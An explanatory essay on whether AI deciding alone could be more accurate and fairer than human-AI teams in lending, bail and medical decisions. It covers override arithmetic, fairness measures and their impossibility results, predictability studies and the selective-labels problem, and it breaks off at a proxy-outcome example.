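# Can AI deciding alone be more accurate and fairer than people working with AI?

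## What is being claimed, and what is compared with what?

Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help judge individual cases, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a mole is cancerous, or a defendant will return for trial. Usually the AI advises and a person decides. The law often requires this, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of AI in high-stakes uses. People commonly assume that a person working with AI will make fewer mistakes than the AI would alone, and that the person will catch the AI's unfair decisions.

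The opposing claim is that, for a given kind of decision, a future AI system acting alone would make fewer mistakes than the best available human-AI team and would also treat groups of people more fairly. It could be true for reading skin photographs but false for deciding whether to take children into care. The same system must be both more accurate and fairer, so an AI that made fewer mistakes overall but wrongly refused people from one ethnic group more often than the team did would not support the claim. Emanuel, Khosla and colleagues (2026) make the accuracy part of the claim for the cognitive work of doctors in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop.

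### One loan application, three arrangements

Suppose a self-employed roofer asks a bank for a loan of 20,000 euros. The bank earns 2,000 euros if the roofer repays and loses 18,000 if the roofer defaults.

With a person alone, a loan officer reads the tax returns and bank statements, talks to the roofer and decides.

In a human-AI team, a statistical model first uses the roofer's records to estimate a 12% chance of default, and the bank's software recommends refusing the loan. The officer sees the recommendation and the file. In conversation, the roofer mentions a two-year contract with a hospital, signed that morning, and the officer approves the loan. This departure from the AI's recommendation is called an override. The contract is private information, a fact about the case that the person deciding has and the AI does not.

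When AI decides alone, the software compares the 12% with the bank's limit of 10% and sends a refusal. No officer opens the file, so the hospital contract counts only if the application form had a place for it.

Teams of people and AI differ in what the AI provides. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a spectrum drawn up by the economist Alex Albright. At one end people receive no algorithmic information, and at the other a rule based on an algorithm dictates the outcome. Teams fall in between, where an official may receive only a prediction ("12% risk of default") or both a prediction and a recommendation ("refuse").

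AI alone removes people only from deciding individual cases. Staff at the bank still chose what the model should predict, gathered the records it learned from and set the 10% limit. They can also audit a sample of refusals each month and switch the system off. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, lists design, live monitoring and later audits as separate points at which people can use their judgment. If the roofer appeals and an officer reconsiders the application, however, a person or a team decides that appeal. A bank whose officers rehear many refusals is using a mixture of AI alone and decisions by people or teams.

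### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators describe these arrangements by the person's position relative to a "loop", the system's cycle of taking in a case and producing a decision. The following definitions come from *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey of AI use in the finance industry, as reported in *Four arrangements, one name*, a blog post by the software vendor Prove AI. With a human in the loop, a person must approve the AI's action. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself and a person can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the AI operates with full autonomy.

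An officer who must sign every loan is "in the loop", while a supervisor who watches a dashboard of automatic decisions is "on the loop". Decisions made with a supervisor on the loop may count as either team decisions or AI alone. Cases where the supervisor reverses an individual refusal are team decisions, but if the supervisor can only halt the whole system when something looks wrong, the system is AI alone.

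The European Commission takes "in the loop" to mean human intervention in every decision cycle, which it considers neither possible nor desirable as a general rule. In *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending in Germany, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) prefer a much wider meaning that covers anyone with a significant influence on the quality of decisions, including the people who build and revise the system. The narrow meaning is more useful here, because under the wide one almost every AI has humans in the loop, whoever decides the case.

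A person's signature is also weak evidence that the person made the decision. Züger and colleagues point to the European Court of Justice's Schufa ruling, named after a German credit-scoring company, in which the court treated a decision as solely automated if the person "draws strongly" on the system's output. An officer who approves every recommendation produces the same decisions as AI alone, with the same errors and unfairness. When the AI advises and a person decides, the results can differ from those of AI alone only if the person overrides some of the recommendations.

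### Why beating people is not enough

The claim requires AI deciding alone to do better than people working with AI. Most headlines about AI and experts report only that a system beat people working without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, distinguishes two ways a team can succeed. If H, A and T stand for the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the team, augmentation means that the team does better than the person (T > H), and synergy means that it does better than both the person and the AI (T > H and T > A). The accuracy half of the claim is that the AI alone does better than even the best team anyone can put together (A > T).

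Two tasks from a single experiment show the difference between augmentation and synergy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. This was augmentation because the AI helped people a great deal, but the AI alone was still the most accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. This was synergy because the team did better than either people or the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, but these two tasks alone cannot establish that.

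If a hospital or bank reports only that people do better with AI than without it, that is not evidence against the claim that AI alone would do better still. Showing that AI beats unaided people doesn't prove the claim either. An AI may beat people on average and still fail on cases that they find easy, and a person who could pick out those cases would improve on it. The argument for AI alone therefore depends on whether people can pick them out.

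### Predicting an outcome and deciding what to do

The 12% in the roofer's file is a prediction. It becomes a decision only when someone adds what the possible outcomes are worth. With a probability of default *p*, the bank expects to gain from the loan if

(1 − *p*) × 2,000 > *p* × 18,000,

which holds when *p* is below 10%. A public lender with a duty to support small firms might accept a 15% risk and approve the same roofer on the same prediction. Neither lender has made a mistake about the roofer.

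Changing the rule can change decisions even when the predictions stay the same. McKay reports that judges in Kentucky already knew whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk when the legislature began in 2011 to recommend release without money bail for low and moderate scores. Albright found that lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just under the cut-off for high risk, although the scoring method had not changed.

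This matters when counting mistakes. The loan officer may override the AI because the hospital contract makes default less likely, and repayment records from many such cases can show whether officers are right. Or the officer may accept the 12% estimate but think the bank ought to lend to local tradespeople anyway. It would be wrong to score that second override as a bad forecast. A fair comparison has to give the AI and the team the same goals, which people have to choose. For German consumer credit, Züger and colleagues define a good decision as at least profitable, low in defaults and lawful, and add that standards such as non-discrimination may also apply.

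Decisions still belong in the comparison, even though they involve more than prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996) defend this view in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, replying to clinicians who said that their job was to change behavior, not to forecast it. They argue that anyone who chooses a treatment believes it will make a good outcome more likely, and that this belief is a prediction.

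### From Meehl's formulas to AI that reads the file

The dispute predates AI, and in 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of combining facts about a person to make a prediction. In the clinical method an expert weighs the facts using judgment, while the statistical method uses a formula or table that always gives the same answer for the same facts. An early study by Theodore Sarbin compared college counselors' predictions of students' grades with those of an equation that used only aptitude scores and high school records. The counselors had this information too, along with other test results, an eight-page personal form and an interview. They predicted grades about as well as the equation for women and less well for men.

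Meehl found about 20 such comparisons. The formula equalled or beat the experts in all but one, and a later correction turned that one into a tie. By 1996 Grove and Meehl had counted 136 studies, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole, job training and bankruptcy. The formula was clearly ahead in 64, the two were about level in 64, and the experts were clearly ahead in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the experts. Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10% in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full report of that meta-analysis.

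Those results mostly compare formulas with people working alone, so they support the weaker conclusion. But Grove and Meehl also addressed the objection that sensible professionals "use both". If the equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts failure, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Someone must decide which prediction to follow, and a team that follows the committee is assuming that the committee is right more often than not when the two disagree.

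Meehl allowed one exception. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody should stick with the equation, because the broken leg is decisive and too rare for any formula to include. The roofer's hospital contract may be a fact of this kind. The exception is narrow because it helps only people who save their overrides for facts this decisive. An officer who sees such a fact in every third file will lose the formula's advantage.

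For decades the exception also had a technical basis. Formulas took in numbers and ticked boxes, so only the expert could read a letter or look at an X-ray. A 1941 scale predicted recovery after electroshock better than the psychiatrists did, but most of its 30 items were ratings that clinicians first had to make by eye. Current systems read letters and X-rays directly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses ten datasets that include skin lesions, colonoscopy findings, customer reviews, news headlines and faked videos. In most of them, the AI judged the same pictures or words as the people. If the roofer's contract is in the file as a scanned page, an AI can now take account of it.

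The person's only remaining advantage is information that never reached the file, though there may still be a lot of it. The Berlin research institute HIIG, where several of the *Crediting Humans* team work, maintains that human judgment is indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. A bank can get more of this information into the file by asking better questions and recording the answers, but someone has to think of the questions.

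### The argument in four premises

The case for AI alone can now be set out in steps.

1. On the task in question, AI alone makes fewer mistakes than people alone.
2. People who see the AI's recommendation cannot tell well enough when it is wrong.
3. Their overrides therefore replace more right answers than wrong ones, and the team ends up less accurate than the AI.
4. The same holds for bias: the AI treats groups more fairly than people do, people cannot tell which recommendations are unfair, and their overrides make the results less fair.

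Premise 3 is partly arithmetic. Take a yes-or-no decision in which both kinds of mistake count equally. If people override a share *r* of recommendations, and a share *q* of those overrides are correct, then

T = A + *r*(2*q* − 1).

The team beats the AI when more than half of the overrides are right, and loses to it when fewer than half are. Premise 1 does not appear in the formula. A mediocre judge with good private information could keep *q* high even when the AI is excellent, so the argument depends mostly on premise 2.

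On average across Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right in 21% of cases, and people took its advice in only 34% of those. In another 13% of cases the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their answer 80% of the time. So people rejected good advice in about 14 of every 100 cases and bad advice in about 10. That puts *q* near 43% and makes the team three or four points less accurate than the AI alone, leaving aside any cases where people abandoned an answer the AI had agreed with. In some of the datasets, however, people with advice outscored the AI.

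The same study exposes a gap in the argument. Premises 2 and 3 are only about teams in which a person receives advice and then decides. Berger and colleagues tested another kind of team, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree, by recombining judgments that people had made without help. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The tree beat the advisory set-up in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Premise 2 does not apply to the tree because nobody in it has to judge the quality of advice.

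If the three judgments were independent and each person was right with probability *h*, the AI alone would beat such a team only when its accuracy exceeded *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²), which is about 94% for people who are right 80% of the time. Real judgments are not independent, though. Tie-breakers tended to make the same mistakes as the AI and rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, which lowers the accuracy the AI needs, perhaps by a lot. Still, beating a doctor or loan officer who has AI advice does not show that an AI would beat the best available team.

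Premise 4 does not follow from the other three, since overrides could reduce accuracy and still narrow a gap between groups. The evidence on this premise is thinner and points both ways. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI designed to reduce bias and some with advice from an AI that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment with 48 participants, in which people made significantly fairer decisions with a visual explanation of the AI's bias than with unexplained advice or no advice. This result does not show whether people given such an explanation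 would also be fairer than an AI whose designers had already corrected the bias.

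## What makes one way of deciding fairer than another?

Someone has to choose a measure of fairness before testing whether AI alone treats groups of people more fairly than a human-AI team does. The philosopher Brian Hedden discusses eleven statistical measures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. Most disputes about AI's fairness concern three of them.

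### Three measures

Suppose the roofer's bank wants to know whether it treats women and men equally. When it predicts that an applicant will default, it flags the applicant and refuses the loan.

Under equal selection rates, the bank approves the same share of each group, for example 60% of women and 60% of men. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) mentions a looser American rule of thumb for hiring, the 80% rule, under which an employer that selects 60% of men should select at least 48% of women. The paper itself uses a version that compares only qualified people.

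Equal error rates mean that the bank makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. If it refuses 5% of the women who would have repaid, it also refuses 5% of the men who would have repaid. This share is the false positive rate. The false negative rate, which is the share of people who would default but whom the bank approves, must also match.

Calibration requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. For example, 12% of applicants with a 12% risk score should default, whether they are women or men. Predictive parity is a similar standard for everyone above the cut-off. If 80% of the flagged men would have defaulted, then 80% of the flagged women would have too.

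Supporters of calibration and supporters of equal error rates can both say they want to treat like cases alike, but they disagree about which cases are alike. Supporters of calibration mean two people with the same score, while supporters of equal error rates mean two people who would both have repaid a loan.

The harm from an error also depends on what happens to the people flagged. A group with many false positives suffers if a court jails those it flags, but may benefit if a city offers them extra help.

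### What the three measures leave out

Two roofers with identical accounts apply for the same loan on the same day. A generous officer approves one, and a strict officer rejects the other. If both officers see a similar mix of women and men, the bank can still score perfectly on all three measures, because those measures compare groups, and this unfairness is between individuals.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a different standard, that a system should treat similar individuals similarly. Someone has to supply a measure of how similar two people are for the task. A fixed formula has an advantage here because it is consistent, but it can also repeat the same mistake every time.

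Fair procedure is a separate matter. A refused applicant may complain that they had no chance to be heard, got no explanation, or weren't judged by a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these complaints don't depend on how anyone else fared. An applicant can have them even if the refusal was correct. One argument for requiring a person to decide is that machines cannot appreciate the moral side of what they do.

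### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied, also correctly, that defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

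Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained how, using an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders the tool does not flag, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it flags.

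The identity comes from counting. In a group of *N* people, *Np* will reoffend, and the tool flags *Np*(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so *Np*(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV flags are false. Dividing this number by the *N*(1 − *p*) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

The table compares a fairly good tool with an excellent one, each applied to two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50% and 20%. Each tool has the same PPV and the same FNR in both groups.

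| Tool and group | Will reoffend | Correct flags | False flags | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 0.8, FNR 0.2, group A | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100 of 500 = 20% |
| PPV 0.8, FNR 0.2, group B | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| PPV 0.98, FNR 0.02, group A | 500 | 490 | 10 | 10 of 500 = 2% |
| PPV 0.98, FNR 0.02, group B | 200 | 196 | 4 | 4 of 800 = 0.5% |

Better prediction shrinks the gap from 15 percentage points to 1.5. But an innocent member of group A is still four times as likely to get a false flag as an innocent member of group B. That ratio depends only on the base rates, through the term *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 1 for group A and one quarter for group B.

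Making the false positive rates match means making more errors in one of the groups. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping PPV at 0.8, the fairly good tool would have to miss 80% of group A's reoffenders instead of 20%. Or it could wrongly flag 160 people in group B instead of 40. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 20%, but half of group B's flags would be wrong.

In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

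In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They set three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can hold approximately only if one of those is nearly true.

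The proof applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgment, so adding or removing a loan officer or a judge doesn't remove the conflict. Some scholars object that the theorem is about incompatible statistics, not fairness itself. The objection has merit because a court could decide that only one of the conditions matters morally, though it would still have to say which one.

### Can anyone predict people's lives that well?

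The gap of 1.5 points required a tool that was right about 98% of the people it flagged and missed only 2% of reoffenders. That accuracy is a reasonable hope for some decisions, such as whether a mole is cancerous, because the answer is already settled when the picture is taken and the evidence may be in the image. It is harder to expect when predicting whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, because that is not yet settled and research on forecasting people's lives has been discouraging.

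The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran and reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when the child was 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. They had up to 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organizers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used four facts about each family did almost as well.

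Six outcomes is a small sample, and AI has changed a lot since 2020. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, therefore used data from the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. For the median outcome, the chosen model improved R² by only 0.01 over a model that used a single fact. The most predictable outcomes were mainly things like height, weight and whether a child's parents were married.

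These results don't cover every case. Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead, while welfare agencies often need predictions only weeks or months ahead, which is probably easier. The study also used standard methods and left out language models. *LifeSentence* (2026), for instance, describes each event in a person's life in words and then trains an existing language model on the descriptions, so that the model can use what it has already learned about jobs, schooling and illness.

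A Dutch contest did include a language model. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. Some of them could train their models on government records of about 4 million people. Their best model flagged 64% of the people who had a child, and only 55% of the people it flagged had one. Its F1 score, which combines those two percentages on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59. A language model and another advanced system each scored 0.57.

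A small survey, with about 1,000 people to train on, worked better. When its best model predicted that someone would have a child, it was right 91% of the time, though it missed 34% of those who had one. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes the scores hard to compare, but the records did not give better predictions after the researchers adjusted for this. The survey's advantage was that it asked people whether they intended to have children. A model that used only that answer scored 0.64, better than most of the contest entries. An AI may therefore gain more from asking good questions than from having millions of extra records.

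Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much chance alone limits prediction, by simulating conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. A model that knew everything else that mattered in the simulation would still miss between 1% and 17% of the people who had children, depending on how many births result from failed contraception, so current models have a lot of room to improve. But nobody has shown that a false negative rate of 2% is within reach for crime, eviction or neglect. Until someone does, groups with different base rates will have noticeably different error rates under any system whose flags are equally reliable for each group.

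### What a person does to the fairness of a prediction

A human-AI team's decisions can be fairer or less fair than the AI's advice. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, illustrate this with an imaginary hospital that has two equally common types of patient and grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The figures are average errors, so lower is better.

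| Type of patient | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The team makes the smallest errors on average, and its errors are almost equal for the two types of patient, so in this hospital AI alone is neither more accurate nor more equal than the team. But type 2 patients were better off before the hospital used AI, so if the types correspond to ethnic groups, the hospital has made its care more accurate on average and more equal by making it worse for one ethnic group.

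Donahue and colleagues prove that this conflict always arises when the team's error on each type of case lies between the person's and the AI's. If every type of patient gains when the doctor starts using the AI, the AI must be better than the doctor on every type. The team then can't beat the AI, because its error on each type is never lower than the AI's. A team with synergy must therefore leave at least one type of patient no better off than with the doctor alone.

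The same reasoning provides the strongest argument for letting AI decide alone. If a future AI is better than people on every type of case, a person who mixes in their own judgment can only add errors. Being better on average for each ethnic group isn't enough, because the AI could still do badly on some cases within a group. The proof doesn't cover Berger and colleagues' tie-breaking teams, because three separate judgments can be more accurate together than any one of them.

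People also bring their own beliefs about groups to a decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that removing sex or race from an AI's data to make it fairer can backfire when a person makes the decision. Suppose a loan officer believes that women default 10 percentage points more often than men with the same finances, when the true difference is 2 points. An AI without data on sex gives the officer one estimate of default risk for women and men together. The officer may use it to correct an overall estimate that was too high or too low, but learns nothing about the difference between women and men, and still treats women as 10 points riskier.

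An AI that gives separate figures for women and men exposes the mistake. In the simplest version of the model, the difference the officer now sees between women and men is

*w* × 10 + (1 − *w*) × 2, where *w* = σ²/(σ² + *n*τ²/2).

Here *n* is the number of past cases behind the AI's figures, σ² is how much outcomes vary from case to case, and τ² is how unsure the officer was to begin with. As *n* grows, *w* falls towards zero and the difference falls towards the true 2 points. If the officer was completely certain to begin with, τ² is zero and *w* stays at 1, so more data doesn't reduce the difference.

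Removing data on sex from the software cuts the gap from 2 points to zero when the AI decides alone, but raises it from about 2 points to 10 when the officer decides. On this measure, the fairest arrangement in the model is for the AI to decide alone without that data, although its predictions become less accurate if the groups really differ.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea on 1,241 people, who guessed how well others had done on a math test. Some saw the average score of similar test-takers of both sexes, and others saw the average for the test-taker's own sex. Participants who saw the combined average rated men higher on the whole, although women had done better. With separate averages, the difference in ratings disappeared. These results are preliminary and do not fit the theory neatly. Participants seem to have misjudged how education relates to scores among women and men, and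 among women and men of the same age and education, separate averages widened the difference in ratings.

In practice, a person can make an AI's output fairer even without correcting a prediction. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there could look at candidates an AI had recommended or go straight to their own search. Kaya and Bogers compared how often qualified women and men made it onto the resulting lists. The AI's own lists were the least fair, the recruiters' unaided lists were fairer, and the fairest came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions and then searched for more. This is evidence against the claim that AI alone can be fairer than people working with AI, at least for that system. It is not conclusive, because recruiters chose when to use the AI, often according to the industry or how hard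 a job was to fill, and the study judged fairness by selection rates, without data on who was hired.

People sometimes correct errors that software could also correct. Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020) describes a standard formula that overestimates the risk of heart disease in East Asian patients. Doctors often compensate by using a different cut-off when prescribing statins to these patients. A hospital could build that cut-off into its system, and doctors would no longer need to make the correction themselves.

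### Choosing the measures first

"Fairer" has no meaning until someone names a measure. A usable test counts AI alone as fairer than people working with AI if it is no worse on any measure declared in advance and better on at least one.

An AI can pass this test despite the impossibility results. Suppose a team performs like the fairly good tool in the first table and the AI like the excellent one. Both have the same selection rates, flagging 50% of group A and 20% of group B. With either one, flags are equally reliable in both groups, and the four-to-one ratio is the same. The gap in false positive rates is 15 points for the team and 1.5 for the AI, so the AI passes.

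Declaring the measures beforehand stops a vendor or a critic from trying all eleven and reporting the most convenient result. Who is entitled to choose the measures is a political question, but they should include each group's own error rates as well as the gaps between groups, because a system can close a gap by wrongly flagging more people in the group it used to treat better. The outcome also has to be chosen carefully, since arrest records, for example, may reflect where police patrol.

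The list of criteria for fairness cannot include a requirement that a person decide, because AI alone would then fail before anyone had collected any data. That requirement is an objection to AI deciding alone no matter how well the AI performs, and people have to weigh that objection against the results.

Sometimes neither way of deciding will be fairer under this test. In a European Commission experiment with hiring and lending professionals, advice from an AI designed to be fair reduced gender bias but not nationality bias (EU Policy Lab, 2025). If an AI acting alone treated women better than a human-AI team did but foreigners worse, neither would count as fairer, and anyone who preferred one would have to justify that trade-off.

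## What would have to be shown?

To show that AI alone is more accurate and fairer than a human-AI team at some task, researchers would have to do six things:

1. Name the decision and the people it affects, such as loans of up to 50,000 euros to self-employed people in Germany.
2. Compare a person alone, AI alone and a team, either on the same cases or on groups of cases formed at random.
3. Use the best team that the institution could realistically run.
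4. Count what happened to people, such as defaults or deaths, and not only scores on a test.
5. Choose the measures of fairness before seeing any results.
6. Check that the results last as staff get used to the AI and new kinds of cases arrive.

Most studies fall well short of this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials published since 2023 in which people made decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written case descriptions, so nobody's loan or treatment depended on the answers.

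### Giving the team a fair chance

AI alone looks better when it is compared with a badly run human-AI team. Suppose the roofer's bank gives its loan officers two minutes per file, shows them the word "refuse" without a reason, and never tells them how their past overrides turned out. If the software beats these officers, the bank has mostly learned that its team is badly run. In a fairer test, people who believe in human-AI teams would design the team themselves, within a fixed budget for staff and time. They might train the officers, or have a second officer break ties, as in the arrangement Berger and colleagues tested.

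They might also decide when the officers see advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use a trial to find which kinds of cases go better with advice, so that an institution can give advice only in those cases. The institution should then test this team on new cases, because a rule chosen for doing well on old cases tends to do less well on new ones.

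No trial can include every possible team. The most that researchers can show is that AI alone beat the best team anyone tried.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Even when a study includes a good team, researchers often can't tell how many mistakes the AI would have made. Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them (15%) offend before trial. An algorithm would also release 600 people, including 500 whom the judge releases. Of those 500, 60 offend. The judge detains the other 100, so researchers can't observe how many of them would have offended if released.

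Nobody knows how many of those 100 would have offended. If none of them had, the algorithm's rate would be 60 out of 600, or 10%. If all of them had, it would be 160 out of 600, or 26.7%. The algorithm does better than the judge only if fewer than 30 of the 100 would have offended.

Scoring the algorithm only on the 500 people whose outcomes are known could make it look better than it is, because the judge may have detained the other 100 for good reasons that weren't recorded in the file. The rate among the 500 is 12%, compared with the judge's 15%. But if 40 of the other 100 would have offended, the algorithm's true rate is 16.7%, which is worse than the judge's.

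Researchers call this the selective labels problem (a "label" in machine learning is a recorded outcome). D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers approved someone the software would have refused, but when they refused someone the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no record.

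The missing records matter especially for fairness. A lender knows which of its loans went bad, but not which refused applicants would have repaid, so it cannot calculate any group's false positive rate from its own records. Equal selection rates are easier to check because they depend only on who got a loan.

The problem mostly disappears when researchers can check the outcome regardless of what anyone decides. If doctors biopsy every mole in a study, they can score the person, the AI and the two working together on all of them.

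### Ways round the missing outcomes

Ben-Michael and colleagues randomize whether the judge sees the AI's recommendation. The judge still makes every decision, so a court can run such an experiment even where the law requires a human to decide.

The missing outcomes cancel out in a comparison of the judge with and without advice. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups. Without advice, the judge releases 600 people, of whom 90 offend and 510 don't. With advice, the judge releases 620, of whom 90 offend and 530 don't. Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. Whatever that number is, the judge detains about 20 fewer of them with advice.

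AI alone did not decide any cases in this trial, so researchers can only calculate a range for how well it would have done. In the earlier example, the algorithm would detain 100 people whom the judge released. Of these, 30 offended and 70 did not, so the algorithm would make 40 more mistakes than the judge. On the 100 people whom it would release and the judge detained, it would make between 100 fewer mistakes and 100 more. Overall, it would make between 60 fewer mistakes per 1,000 defendants and 140 more.

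Using both random groups narrows the range, as D'Amour explains. Suppose the algorithm would release 600 people in each group. In the group without advice, 60 of them offended, 440 did not and the judge detained 100, so between 60 and 160 would offend if all 600 were released. In the group with advice, 70 offended, 420 did not and the judge detained 110, so the range is 70 to 180. The groups should be alike, so the number for both lies between 70 and 160, apart from sampling error.

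The range is narrower when the judge detains few of the people the AI would release. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges choose between cash bail and release without a deposit. In an earlier draft, they report that the judge decided 943 of the cases without seeing the risk score's advice, and demanded cash bail in 89 where the score would have recommended release (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024). The range was narrow enough to show that the score alone would have demanded unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

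This design is useful for assessing claims about future AI because researchers can use the files from one trial to test systems built after it. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, a language model. But a new system can use only the information the court recorded.

The method assumes that defendants don't find out whether the judge saw a recommendation, and that advice in one case does not affect the judge's decisions in others. It also scores each decision only by what the defendant would do if released, and leaves out the effects of cash bail or jail on that person.

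A second approach, called contraction, uses differences between judges (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, *The Selective Labels Problem*, 2017). Where courts assign cases more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 people, while a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000, and 90 of those 600 offend. Researchers take the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 300 whom the algorithm rates as riskiest. If fewer than 90 of the remaining 600 offend, the algorithm appears to beat the strict judge.

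Contraction needs no new trial, but it cannot test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. It can also make the algorithm look better than it is, because the lenient judge had already detained 100 people, some of whom the algorithm might have released. Unless the algorithm would have detained them too, the result measures a lenient judge and an algorithm working in sequence rather than AI alone.

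*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that some researchers have instead filled in the missing outcomes by assuming that anyone whom several decision-makers consistently rejected would have turned out badly. This treats human decision-makers as right whenever they agree, which is part of what the comparison is supposed to test.

The most direct design would let the AI alone decide a random share of the cases. The missing outcomes would then cancel out when comparing the AI with the team too, and researchers could measure how many more or fewer mistakes it made. But such a trial is rarely lawful or practical. The law often requires a judge or an official to decide, and a court would be jailing people based on the decisions of a system it was still testing. Defendants could hardly consent freely when the alternative might also be jail.

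A bank, unlike a court, can lend to a random sample of people whom its officers would refuse and its software would approve, and then see who repays. This can be expensive. At the roofer's bank, a loan with a 12% risk of default loses 400 euros on average, so 1,000 such loans would cost the bank about 400,000 euros. Without such a test, studies of AI alone in bail decisions will usually produce a range of estimates. If that range includes results both better and worse than the team's, the study hasn't settled which is better.

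### When the record measures the wrong thing

Complete records can still mislead if they record the wrong outcome. A proxy outcome is a recorded event that stands in for what an institution wants to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs as a proxy for need, because sicker patients usually cost more to treat.

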